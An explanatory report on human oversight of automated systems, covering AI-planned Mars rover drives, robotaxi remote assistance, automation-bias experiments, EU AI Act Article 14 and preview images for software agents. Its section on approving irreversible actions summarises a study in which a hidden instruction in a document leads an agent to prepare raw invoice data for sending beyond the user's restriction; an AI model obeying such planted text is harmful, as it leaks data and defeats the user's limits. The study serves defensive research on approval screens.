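Stopping is much easier to automate than recovery. Perseverance has driven about 90 percent of its distance autonomously, but *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) notes that getting a rover out of a sand trap still takes extensive human work. Months of effort failed to free the rover Spirit in 2009. People also use detailed models on Earth to check Perseverance's arm movements for collisions before the arm moves. They have time for this because the rocks around a parked rover don't move.

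### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model used orbital images and slope data to choose waypoints, places where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

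According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and checked the route for hazards. The human drivers then made minor changes using ground-level images that the model had not received, which showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly. Simulation cannot replace this kind of review, because a simulated drive can be no more accurate than its terrain data.

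On the second drive, the plan let the rover's own software choose a path only within the "keep-in zones" shown in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*. Human drivers had set the first stretch of the route from pictures of the ground ahead.

The same map shows the planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange. NASA drew the actual route from data the rover sent after the drive. Anthropic says the rover followed the planned path, but none of these accounts gives the distance between the two routes.

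The result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well the AI model had judged the ground, because there were only two drives, people had corrected the plan, and the rover's own software was steering. A map of two routes also does not show timing. A rover that slips by 20 percent while driving straight ahead follows its planned line exactly but is always behind schedule. Being late matters much less with waypoints, because new instructions take effect at a place rather than at a set time.

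### Robotaxis that may decline advice

Most robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who answer a vehicle's questions but do not drive it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. The vehicle sends a question about which lane the cones close, and an assistant looks at live camera images and answers. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path. The vehicle's software remains in control. It evaluates the proposal and may stop instead of following it.

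In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. The reply from Aurora, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), says that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Motional replied that its vehicles check their surroundings at the moment of execution, which amounts to a precondition. Waymo described a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility said that its system blocks expired commands, but did not say how long a command remains valid.

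Markey's investigation produced these figures for one-way delay, published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for assistants in the United States, 250 ms for those abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to assistant, 80 ms back |
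| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office criticises the wide range and warns that a remote assistant could give outdated guidance. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. In its letter, Zoox responds to the general worry about outdated guidance by saying that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on an old picture if that guidance conflicted with reality.

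The assistant's thinking time probably matters more than these delays. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to review the request. If the assistant looks away from a pedestrian three seconds before the answer arrives, the pedestrian may have walked 4.5 metres by then. The extra 100 milliseconds from an overseas centre adds only 15 centimetres. Waymo also says its vehicles resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Each answer should therefore carry the number of its request, so that a late answer cannot affect the vehicle's next decision.

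A more serious issue is whether vehicles reject bad advice. Markey's office doubts that they do because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The vehicle sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the arms were still out. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

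Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely at Waymo's usual delay, since the vehicle had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question. An expiry time would not have helped, because the answer was wrong from the start.

The incident shows a limit of onboard refusal. A vehicle can measure whether a suggested path is clear, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its software could not settle. The builder could treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "Yes" would have kept the vehicle waiting, whereas a wrong "No" could have killed a child. The builder could require a second assistant to confirm "No", or keep the vehicle waiting until its cameras show that the bus has folded its arms or driven off. None of these sources tests either safeguard.

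Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar case from January 2024. A Waymo vehicle drove through a red light after an incorrect remote command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that calling such commands "advice" leaves nobody accountable for them. He would hold the manufacturer responsible when its software accepts bad advice.

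Outsiders cannot calculate from these cases how often vehicles follow wrong advice, because every company refused to tell Markey how often its assistants intervene.

Companies also rely on safe stops. Motional and Nuro say in their letters that their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection. Markey's office points out that this assumes a vehicle can find a safe place without help. Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and whose software misjudged the crash. The vehicle began to pull over without waiting for its remote centre to respond, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. A safe stop therefore needs its own preconditions, such as nobody being under the car.

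Tesla is an exception among the seven because its operators may drive a vehicle directly as a last resort. Tesla's letter says that they can start only when the vehicle is stationary and the connection is good, and that it enforces a top speed of 10 miles per hour. A speed limit restricts how far the vehicle can move before an operator's correction takes effect:

distance = speed × (round trip + reaction time)

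During a round trip of 0.6 seconds plus a reaction time of one second, a vehicle travels about 7 metres at 10 miles per hour and 1.4 metres at 2 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### The cost of refusing and waiting

An onboard check can also reject correct input. On three Martian days early in its mission, Curiosity rejected a visual odometry estimate because its value for the rover's tilt differed from the motion sensors'. Rankin and colleagues later found that the estimates had been right and the motion sensors' settings were wrong. Similarly, if a faulty sensor detects a wall in front of a robotaxi, the vehicle will reject a human's order to follow a good path, and someone may have to go and retrieve it. Tesla cites avoiding the wait for retrieval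 as a reason for allowing direct control.

Safeguards stopped or prevented 116 of Curiosity's 738 drives in its first seven years, 63 of them because of faults related to driving. Rankin and colleagues do not say how many of these stops were unnecessary. The loss was moderate, since the rover still covered 91.7 percent of the distance its planners had attempted.

The overseer therefore needs a way to override a refusal without turning off every check. An override should specify one check and its new limit, and expire after a single use. Before she overrides a refusal, the machine should send her the measurement that caused it, because she may be wrong. If she cannot explain the measurement, she should ask for another observation before resending the order.

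Waiting for observations can cause far more delay than refusals. Perseverance took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres on 10 December, and a signal took about 20 minutes each way. Anthropic says the model built its routes from ten-metre segments. If the team had waited for a confirmed position after each segment, the 24 waits would have added at least 16 hours.

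## Testing whether overseers are misled

Onboard checks limit the harm an overseer can do with a false belief, but they don't show how often a display misleads her. Most studies of predictive displays don't show this either, because they measure speed, errors and how hard people find the task. Cardinaels and colleagues, for example, recorded driving time, pauses and reported effort.

Users' speed, confidence and accuracy can all improve while they believe something false. If the rover's overseer thinks that a sensor measured the position shown on the display, she will probably decide faster and worry less. She will also make no more mistakes than a colleague who knows that the position is calculated, unless the wheels slip and make the calculation wrong.

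*Shared Control For Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Khurshid, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah) describes a display that draws a robot's last known real state in silver and its predicted state in gold. The gold robot actually shows the pose that the software has just commanded. The researchers planned to compare task performance and subjective ratings with and without the prediction. Neither measure would show whether operators mistook the gold robot for the real one.

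Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a suitable measure in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated robots on rough ground. Besides task efficiency, collisions and mental load, they propose scoring how often the operator correctly interprets the robot's own judgement as shown on the interface. This would detect an operator who misreads a label. But an operator who correctly reads a wrong prediction would get a perfect score, so a test must also compare where the operator believes the robot is with where it actually is.

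### Experiments with deliberate errors

Aviation researchers have tested what happens when a prediction is wrong. In a study of 18 pilots, *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) compared how much three displays helped pilots avoid other aircraft and how much workload each imposed. In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) had pilots fly a simulator with a display that predicted the paths of their own aircraft and an intruder.

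When the predictions were correct, adding more of them improved the pilots' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment the prediction was occasionally wrong, and performance fell somewhat, particularly when the wrong prediction showed a more complex conflict. But the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was and seemed to divide their attention fairly sensibly between it and the aircraft's actual state.

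This is good evidence that people can cope with predictions that are sometimes wrong. However, the pilots knew the error rate and had current data to check against, while the controllers in Dakar who watched AF447's virtual flight had neither.

People do worse in some other experiments, even when they have all the information they need to check an automated aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of checking other information. This bias leads people to miss problems because the aid did not announce them, or to follow wrong instructions from the aid.

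In a simulated flying task, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

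| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. An experimenter who measured only the overall score would have overlooked this difference and recommended the aid.

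The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. Their average guess was that it was correct 82 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 percent. Asking them how much they trusted the aid would therefore not have exposed the problem. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

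In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, adding a second crew member, and telling students in training that they must check each instruction made no measurable difference. Only training that explained the two kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

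The failure of "Verify" should worry builders who rely on labels, but the word appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it did not indicate which ones to doubt. "Recorded 60 s ago" gives the overseer specific information and may work better, although this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

Experienced people make similar errors. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than controllers working without it.

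### What happens at the first failure

How much work a person leaves to the machine also matters. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people operate a simulated robot arm with different kinds of automation. More advanced automation improved performance and lowered workload when it worked, but its failures had severe consequences.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) explains how the team arranged a failure. Some participants steered by hand, some steered with the help of an orange guidance line, and some watched an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with perfect automation and then did six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, which led towards a table, and the warning for nearby obstacles also failed.

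The autopilot was best on ordinary trials and worst on the seventh trial. The guidance line also helped on ordinary trials, and it did little extra harm when it was wrong. This is encouraging for predictive displays, which also leave the decision to a person. But these participants were steering the arm themselves and could watch it through three cameras. An overseer who only approves the next leg of a drive is less involved and sees an out-of-date picture.

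In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts when the aid first failed in this way. The drop was much smaller for the half who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see what the advice would lead to. The side view also improved their answers to questions about the traffic.

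An interface can therefore help people recover from a wrong recommendation by showing the raw data behind it. This supports keeping the rover's last observed position on screen beside the predicted one.

Wickens also cites a meta-analysis of studies that varied the amount of automation. With more automation, people performed better in normal operation but worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about the situation. The last effect was weak but statistically significant, and he cautions that the correlation does not prove that poor awareness caused the poor response to failures. A test should therefore measure both what overseers believe and what they do.

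### A test for the rover's display

None of these experiments tested whether people took a predicted state for an observed one under a long delay. A builder could adapt their methods to find out, and would need at least three displays:

- *Observed only* shows the last recorded position and its age.
- *Predicted only* shows the calculated present position.
- *Labelled combined* shows both, with their sources and times, and a range for the predicted one.

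The procedure below is a proposal.

1. Assign each overseer to one display at random. Train her until she can explain every item on it.
2. Let her supervise ordinary drives for several hours. She should approve routes and stop the rover when she thinks it necessary, as she would at work.
3. Insert a divergence of known size at a moment she cannot predict, such as 20 percent slip from time 0. Give other overseers 10 or 50 percent slip, or stop the reports entirely.
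4. Record what she orders and when.
5. Freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask her about the rover.

The last step follows Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The screen must be blank so that she cannot look up the answers. Some freezes should come during ordinary drives, or she will learn that a freeze means trouble. The questions should also cover the battery, the heading and the next waypoint, so that she does not start paying special attention to the position labels.

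Suppose the freeze comes at 100 seconds, just after the position recorded at 40 seconds has arrived. The predicted-only display shows the rover at 9.2 metres. The combined display adds the recorded position of 3.2 metres and a range of 7.4 to 9.2 metres.

| Question | Correct answer | A revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the rover now? | 8.0 m | 3.2 m, because she took the last observation for the present |
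| How old is the newest recorded position? | 60 s | "A few seconds", because she counted from its arrival |
| Did a sensor measure the present position you gave? | No | "Yes", because she took the prediction for an observation |
| How near and how far could the rover be? | A range that includes 8.0 m | "Exactly 9.2 m", because she ignored the uncertainty |

The third question is the most important. On firm ground the drawn rover is in the right place, so an overseer who thinks a sensor measured its position will still answer the first question correctly. With the predicted-only display, "I don't know" is the right answer to the second question, and a guess of a few seconds counts as a false belief.

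### Scoring beliefs and decisions

The answer to the first question gives the belief error:

belief error = believed position − actual position

An overseer who copies the drawing at 100 seconds is wrong by +1.2 metres, and one who reports the old observation is wrong by −4.8 metres, so the sign and size of the error show which mistake she made. In *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) asked 24 pilots for similar numerical estimates of where and when two aircraft would be closest.

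Part of the belief error may be unavoidable. At 60 seconds the rover is at 4.8 metres, but the best available estimate is 6.0 because no evidence of slipping has arrived. "About 6 metres, if the ground is firm" is therefore a good answer, even though it is off by 1.2 metres. The experimenter should also compare each answer with the best estimate possible from the data on the screen.

For the same reason, time to notice should start when the first evidence reaches the screen. If the evidence arrives 70 seconds after a slip begins and the overseer orders a stop at 100 seconds, she noticed within 30 seconds. Counting from the start of the slip would add 70 seconds that neither she nor the display could affect. Overseers who never notice must stay in the results as "not noticed by the end of the drive", because leaving them out would make the worst display look faster than it is.

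A wrong approval is an order she approves although the rover's actual state makes it unsafe or useless, such as the turn that starts before the gap. The experimenter should separate wrong approvals she gave before the evidence arrived from those she gave afterward, because only the later ones show that she missed something on the screen. The earlier ones show that her orders need preconditions.

Needless stops are the stops she orders when nothing is wrong. They matter because an overseer who stops the rover every minute will catch every divergence. Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from her readiness to say that something is wrong, combines the two rates in one figure:

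*d′* = z(share of divergences she stops for) − z(share of normal drives she stops)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose overseers with one display stop for 80 percent of divergences and 5 percent of normal drives, which gives a *d′* of 2.5. With another display they stop for 90 percent of divergences but also 40 percent of normal drives, which gives a *d′* of 1.5. Overseers with the second display detect more divergences but are worse at telling a slipping rover from one that is driving normally.

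### How many overseers

Suppose overseers notice 60 percent of divergences with one display and 80 percent with another. The usual requirement is an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference (the power) and a 5 percent chance of announcing one when none exists. The number of independent trials for each display is then:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

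The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Detection rates | Independent trials per display |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |

With only 12 people per display, the chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 60 and 80 percent is less than one in five. A result of "no significant difference" from such a small study is therefore weak evidence that the detection rates are the same.

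The builder may want to save money by giving each overseer several divergences. But trials by one person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. The number of trials must then grow:

trials needed = 82 × (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation between one person's trials)

If each person does four trials and the correlation is 0.3, she needs 39 people for each display, which gives 156 trials. Each additional trial per person reduces the number of people needed by less. At that correlation, she would need at least 25 people for each display, however many trials each person did.

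Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure because it is totally unexpected. Each person can have only one first failure, so repeating trials with the same person doesn't measure genuine surprise. A builder who wants to measure it needs 82 people for each display, or 246 for all three. If she compares every pair of displays and divides the 5 percent significance level among the three comparisons, she needs 109 people for each display.

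Few organisations have that many trained overseers. They can instead compare the displays on a large group of newcomers, then test the best one on the trained overseers they have. A small test can still find serious faults. A display that misleads 30 percent of overseers has a 97 percent chance of misleading at least one in a group of ten.

Testing ten people and finding no false beliefs proves little, because a display that misleads a quarter of its users would pass that test about one time in 18. To be 95 percent confident that a display misleads fewer than 5 percent of its users, the builder would need to test 59 independent overseers and find no false beliefs.

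### When divergences are frequent or announced

Putting a divergence between the predicted and observed states in every second drive can make the worse display score better, although it produces a lot of data in an afternoon.

Suppose an overseer notices slipping only if she compares a new position with the earlier prediction, and six reports arrive before it is too late to act. Her chance of noticing is:

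1 − (1 − chance that she checks a given report)⁶

In a test with frequent divergences, an overseer might check half the reports and notice 98 percent of the divergences. At work, after months without one, she might check one report in twenty and notice 26 percent. Suppose a second display has an automatic alarm that catches 80 percent of divergences even if she never checks a report. The display without the alarm would do better in the test, by 98 percent to 80, but the one with the alarm would do better at work, by 80 percent to 26. These figures are invented, but they show that a test with frequent divergences can rank displays in the wrong order as well as misstate the size of the difference between them.

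Telling participants to watch for slipping wheels has much the same effect, since it makes them check more often. Telling them only that the system is imperfect seems to be less of a problem. Skitka's students knew their aid was imperfect and still made many errors, although it failed on about one event in eight.

Frequent divergences in a test also make stopping seem justified more often than it would be at work. Suppose an overseer stops for 80 percent of divergences and on 20 percent of normal drives. If half the drives in the test contain a divergence, 80 percent of her stops are justified. If only one drive in 500 contains a divergence, as might happen at work, less than 1 percent of her stops are justified, and her employer will soon tell her to stop less often.

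The long practice in the robot arm experiment is a good model because it gave people time to get used to a working system, but a few hours cannot reproduce months without a failure. An organisation with many overseers could come closer to those conditions by occasionally replacing a live feed with a simulated drive during an ordinary shift. The overseers would agree to this in advance without knowing the dates. Another person would have to watch the real machine during the simulation, and the software would have to stop the overseer's simulated commands from reaching it.

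### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias".

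The article does not specify how many overseers a display may mislead, and it does not itself require an experiment to find out. Students whom Skitka had explicitly taught about these errors still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. An auditor should therefore ask for results from people using the display, and not accept a warning in the manual as proof that the oversight works.

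Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Robotaxis mostly fall outside Article 14 because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

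## Showing the predicted outcome of a software agent's action

A software agent that works in someone's documents or email may ask to do something irreversible. The overseer then has to judge a state that will exist only if she approves. World models of software can draw this state in advance. The image shows a predicted state, like the rover on its overseer's map, but it looks like a screenshot, which people normally take as a record of what was on a screen.

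Suppose an agent is tidying an Excel workbook and asks to delete a sheet called "Old prices". Excel cannot undo this. The overseer wants to know how the deletion will affect the rest of the workbook, especially three totals on a sheet called "Summary".

### From a proposed click to a synthetic screenshot

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built a world model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It produces a preview in two stages:

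1. A model that reads both images and text receives the current screenshot and the proposed action. It writes a short description of the change, such as "Old prices disappears and Summary becomes the active sheet."
2. An image-editing model receives the current screenshot and the description, and produces a synthetic screenshot of the result.

The researchers split the work because a click usually changes only a small part of the screen. A model that predicts all the pixels at once uses much of its capacity to predict parts that stay the same.

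They trained the model on recordings of agents using the three programs, with a screenshot from before and after each action. GPT-5 compared the two screenshots and described the differences. The first stage learned to write this description without seeing the second screenshot, and the second stage learned to draw that screenshot. The first stage then had further training with this reward:

reward = judge's score − *β* × length penalty

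The judge was a language model that compared each description with GPT-5's. The penalty, weighted by *β*, discouraged descriptions much longer or shorter than GPT-5's, because these tended to include changes that the action did not cause.

The preview can be wrong even if both stages work as intended, because the world model observes only the screen. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for such models, points out that real software also has a hidden state, including its settings and whatever the user has created. If the totals on Summary use figures from Old prices, for example, deleting that sheet will turn the totals into error messages. The preview would probably still show them intact, because the screenshot doesn't show the formulas and the image editor is supposed to leave anything the description doesn't mention unchanged.

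### How accurate the previews were

Guan and colleagues tested the descriptions and the synthetic screenshots separately.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Description, as scored by GPT-5 (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action from the description as from the real screenshot | 50% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same | 39% | 47% |
| Text in the synthetic screenshot, as scored by an automatic reader (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.72 |

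GPT-5 gave partial credit for each part of the screen, so a score of 0.69 does not mean that 69 percent of the descriptions were right. The comparison of actions is easier to interpret. An agent chose the same action from the description as from the real screenshot only about half the time. Replacing a picture with a few sentences, even accurate ones, may cause some of the disagreement.

The text score is a concern for approvals because the overseer usually needs to check the names and numbers in an office document. A synthetic screenshot with the right menus but a wrong digit could still lead her to approve the wrong action.

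The researchers then gave the previews to agents. Each agent proposed several actions, saw a preview of each and chose one. In one task, an agent had to protect an Excel workbook with a password, and the previews helped it choose "Protect Workbook" over two irrelevant clicks. These are the completion rates:

| Agent | No preview | Synthetic screenshot | Screenshot and description |
|---|---|---|---|
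| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

The screenshots helped every agent, but by less than three percentage points. All four did worse with the description added than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no preview. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up. The agents used models that are now old, and newer ones may use previews better or need them less.

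### Approving something irreversible

Previews are appealing because many people dislike finding out afterwards what an agent has done. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports that nearly all of them were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it first. It recommends a visual preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to others.

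The software does not need a world model to show the overseer an email, however, because the draft already contains the actual text, recipient and attachments. It can also delete Old prices in a copy of the workbook and show her the result, including any error messages. The result would be an observed state of the copy, which is much better evidence than a drawing. But a copy does not help when the action affects the outside world, since a copied email program would send a real email. World models are most useful when the software can neither show the finished result nor test the action safely.

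*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people benefit from seeing an action's consequences. In one of its scenarios, the user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look harmless, as would a perfect synthetic screenshot of the sent message.

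Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
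| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The consequence statement seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the full log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

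Software can derive such a statement from a record of what the agent did to each file, without a learned model of what screens look like. The statements in the experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on a confident but wrong statement, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Whether a false picture is worse than a false sentence

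A realistic false screenshot may mislead an overseer more than a false sentence would. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies described here compared the two.

A synthetic screenshot may mislead an overseer more than a written prediction would, partly because it looks like a record, whereas people recognise a sentence about the future as a claim. A picture also has to fill in details that a sentence can omit. "The sheet will disappear" leaves out the totals, but a synthetic screenshot of Summary has to show some number in each cell. An overseer could easily take familiar numbers there as confirmation that the totals will survive.

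On the other hand, she might be able to tell from blurred or garbled text that a model generated the picture. This cue would become less reliable as image models improve, as with the blurry point cloud in remote driving.

*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with people. Twenty-four people wore augmented-reality headsets while they painted on a tablet, played a game and mixed a drink. The full system showed them generated pictures of what would happen if they made a particular mistake, along with videos of how to do each step. In painting, people with the full system completed more steps without a recorded error than with ordinary headset guidance, and they understood the task better afterwards than people who had only the videos. The analysis was exploratory, and painting was the only task with reported benefits.

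These participants were deciding on their own actions, not approving an agent's. Interviews showed, however, that some had matched the visible outcome without understanding what it would allow or prevent later. An overseer who checks only that Summary looks right would make the same mistake.

In a six-person pilot by Sun and colleagues, participants rarely opened optional previews while they were working. The two who had the consequence picture directly in view said they consulted it before acting. A preview should therefore appear in the approval request, without a click to open it.

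To test the conjecture, a builder could show half the overseers a false prediction as a sentence and the other half the same prediction as a screenshot. The builder could then compare how many in each group approve the action and how many think the result has already happened.

### Errors over several steps

An agent may ask for approval of a whole plan, so the overseer may want to see its final result. The world model then has to predict each step from its own previous prediction, and any mistake carries over into later screens. If every step has the same chance of being right and errors are independent:

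chance that all steps are right = (accuracy per step)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | All 5 steps right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 72% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |

At 95 percent, a preview can cover only two steps and still be completely right at least 90 percent of the time.

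Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose a model is always right in half the programs it works with and 90 percent accurate in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95 percent, but it gets all ten steps right 67 percent of the time and all twenty right 56 percent of the time. These rates are higher than those in the table, but in the difficult programs a twenty-step preview is right only 12 percent of the time. Small flaws can also build up, because it is harder to predict the next screen from a slightly garbled one than from a real one.

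Measurements of the decay are rather indirect. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a choice between the true next state of a computer and a similar false one. The models chose correctly 77 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they wrote the whole procedure for a task, only 50 to 65 percent of the procedures matched a reference. With a relevant tutorial, 85 to 95 percent did. Planning a procedure is a different task from recognising a screen, so these figures do not give an accuracy per step.

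The simplest remedy is to start each preview from a real screenshot taken after the previous step, as the rover's display restarts from each recorded position. If each preview has a 95 percent chance of being right, the overseer would still see an average of one wrong preview in a twenty-step job, but that error would not carry over into the next preview.

Sun and colleagues avoid the accumulation differently, by drawing a later step onto the current scene. But the resulting image leaves out everything that should happen between the current scene and that step, so it has the same problem as the mixed-time images of traffic.

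### When agents receive the predictions

In most research on software world models, AI agents receive the predictions. The results are relevant to overseers mainly because they show how a reader can misuse even an accurate prediction.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in a simulator before carrying them out in games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, average success fell for six models and rose for only two.

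Qian and colleagues also found a problem when models used a video generator to help answer questions about pictures. A model would often form a guess, then run a simulation to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that fitted it, reinforcing the model's mistake. They recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing the one that best matches the observation.

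Something similar might happen in an approval request. If the agent proposes to "delete the unused sheet Old prices", the word "unused" becomes part of the world model's input. The preview may then show intact totals because the agent assumed that nothing depended on the sheet, and the overseer would mistake that assumption for independent evidence. Giving the world model only the exact click or command would be safer.

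An agent's success does not prove that its predictions are accurate. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what would happen next in two text-based environments. Its prediction accuracy rose from 46 to 57 percent in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and from 37 to 72 percent in ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. They then trained it on the wrong outcomes, and its accuracy fell to 27 percent in ALFWorld and 10 percent in ScienceWorld.

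With a list of permitted actions, the model trained on wrong outcomes still completed 34.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks at the first attempt, compared with 37.3 percent for the correctly trained model and 11.5 percent for the untrained one. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than correct predictions. An auditor who reads that a world model made an agent more successful would still need to check how often its previews were right.

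Accuracy should also be measured on actions that go wrong. If one deletion in a hundred damages another sheet, a world model that never shows damage is right 99 percent of the time but, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, gives the operator no warning of the failure.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed almost all prediction errors by running each proposed action on a virtual machine, taking real screenshots of the result and then resetting the machine. With screenshots from two steps ahead, one agent's success rate on 360 desktop tasks rose from 47.4 to 50.6 percent. When the agent had a tutorial for each task, the same screenshots made practically no difference (57.4 percent without them and 57.7 percent with them).

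The agent failed most often because it misjudged whether the task was complete. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one family of models and did not train them to use future screenshots, so other agents may benefit more. A person may also be better than the agent at recognising a finished task. But an overseer who doesn't know what the result should look like cannot judge a preview of it, so the approval request should include the original instruction and, ideally, a short guide to the task.

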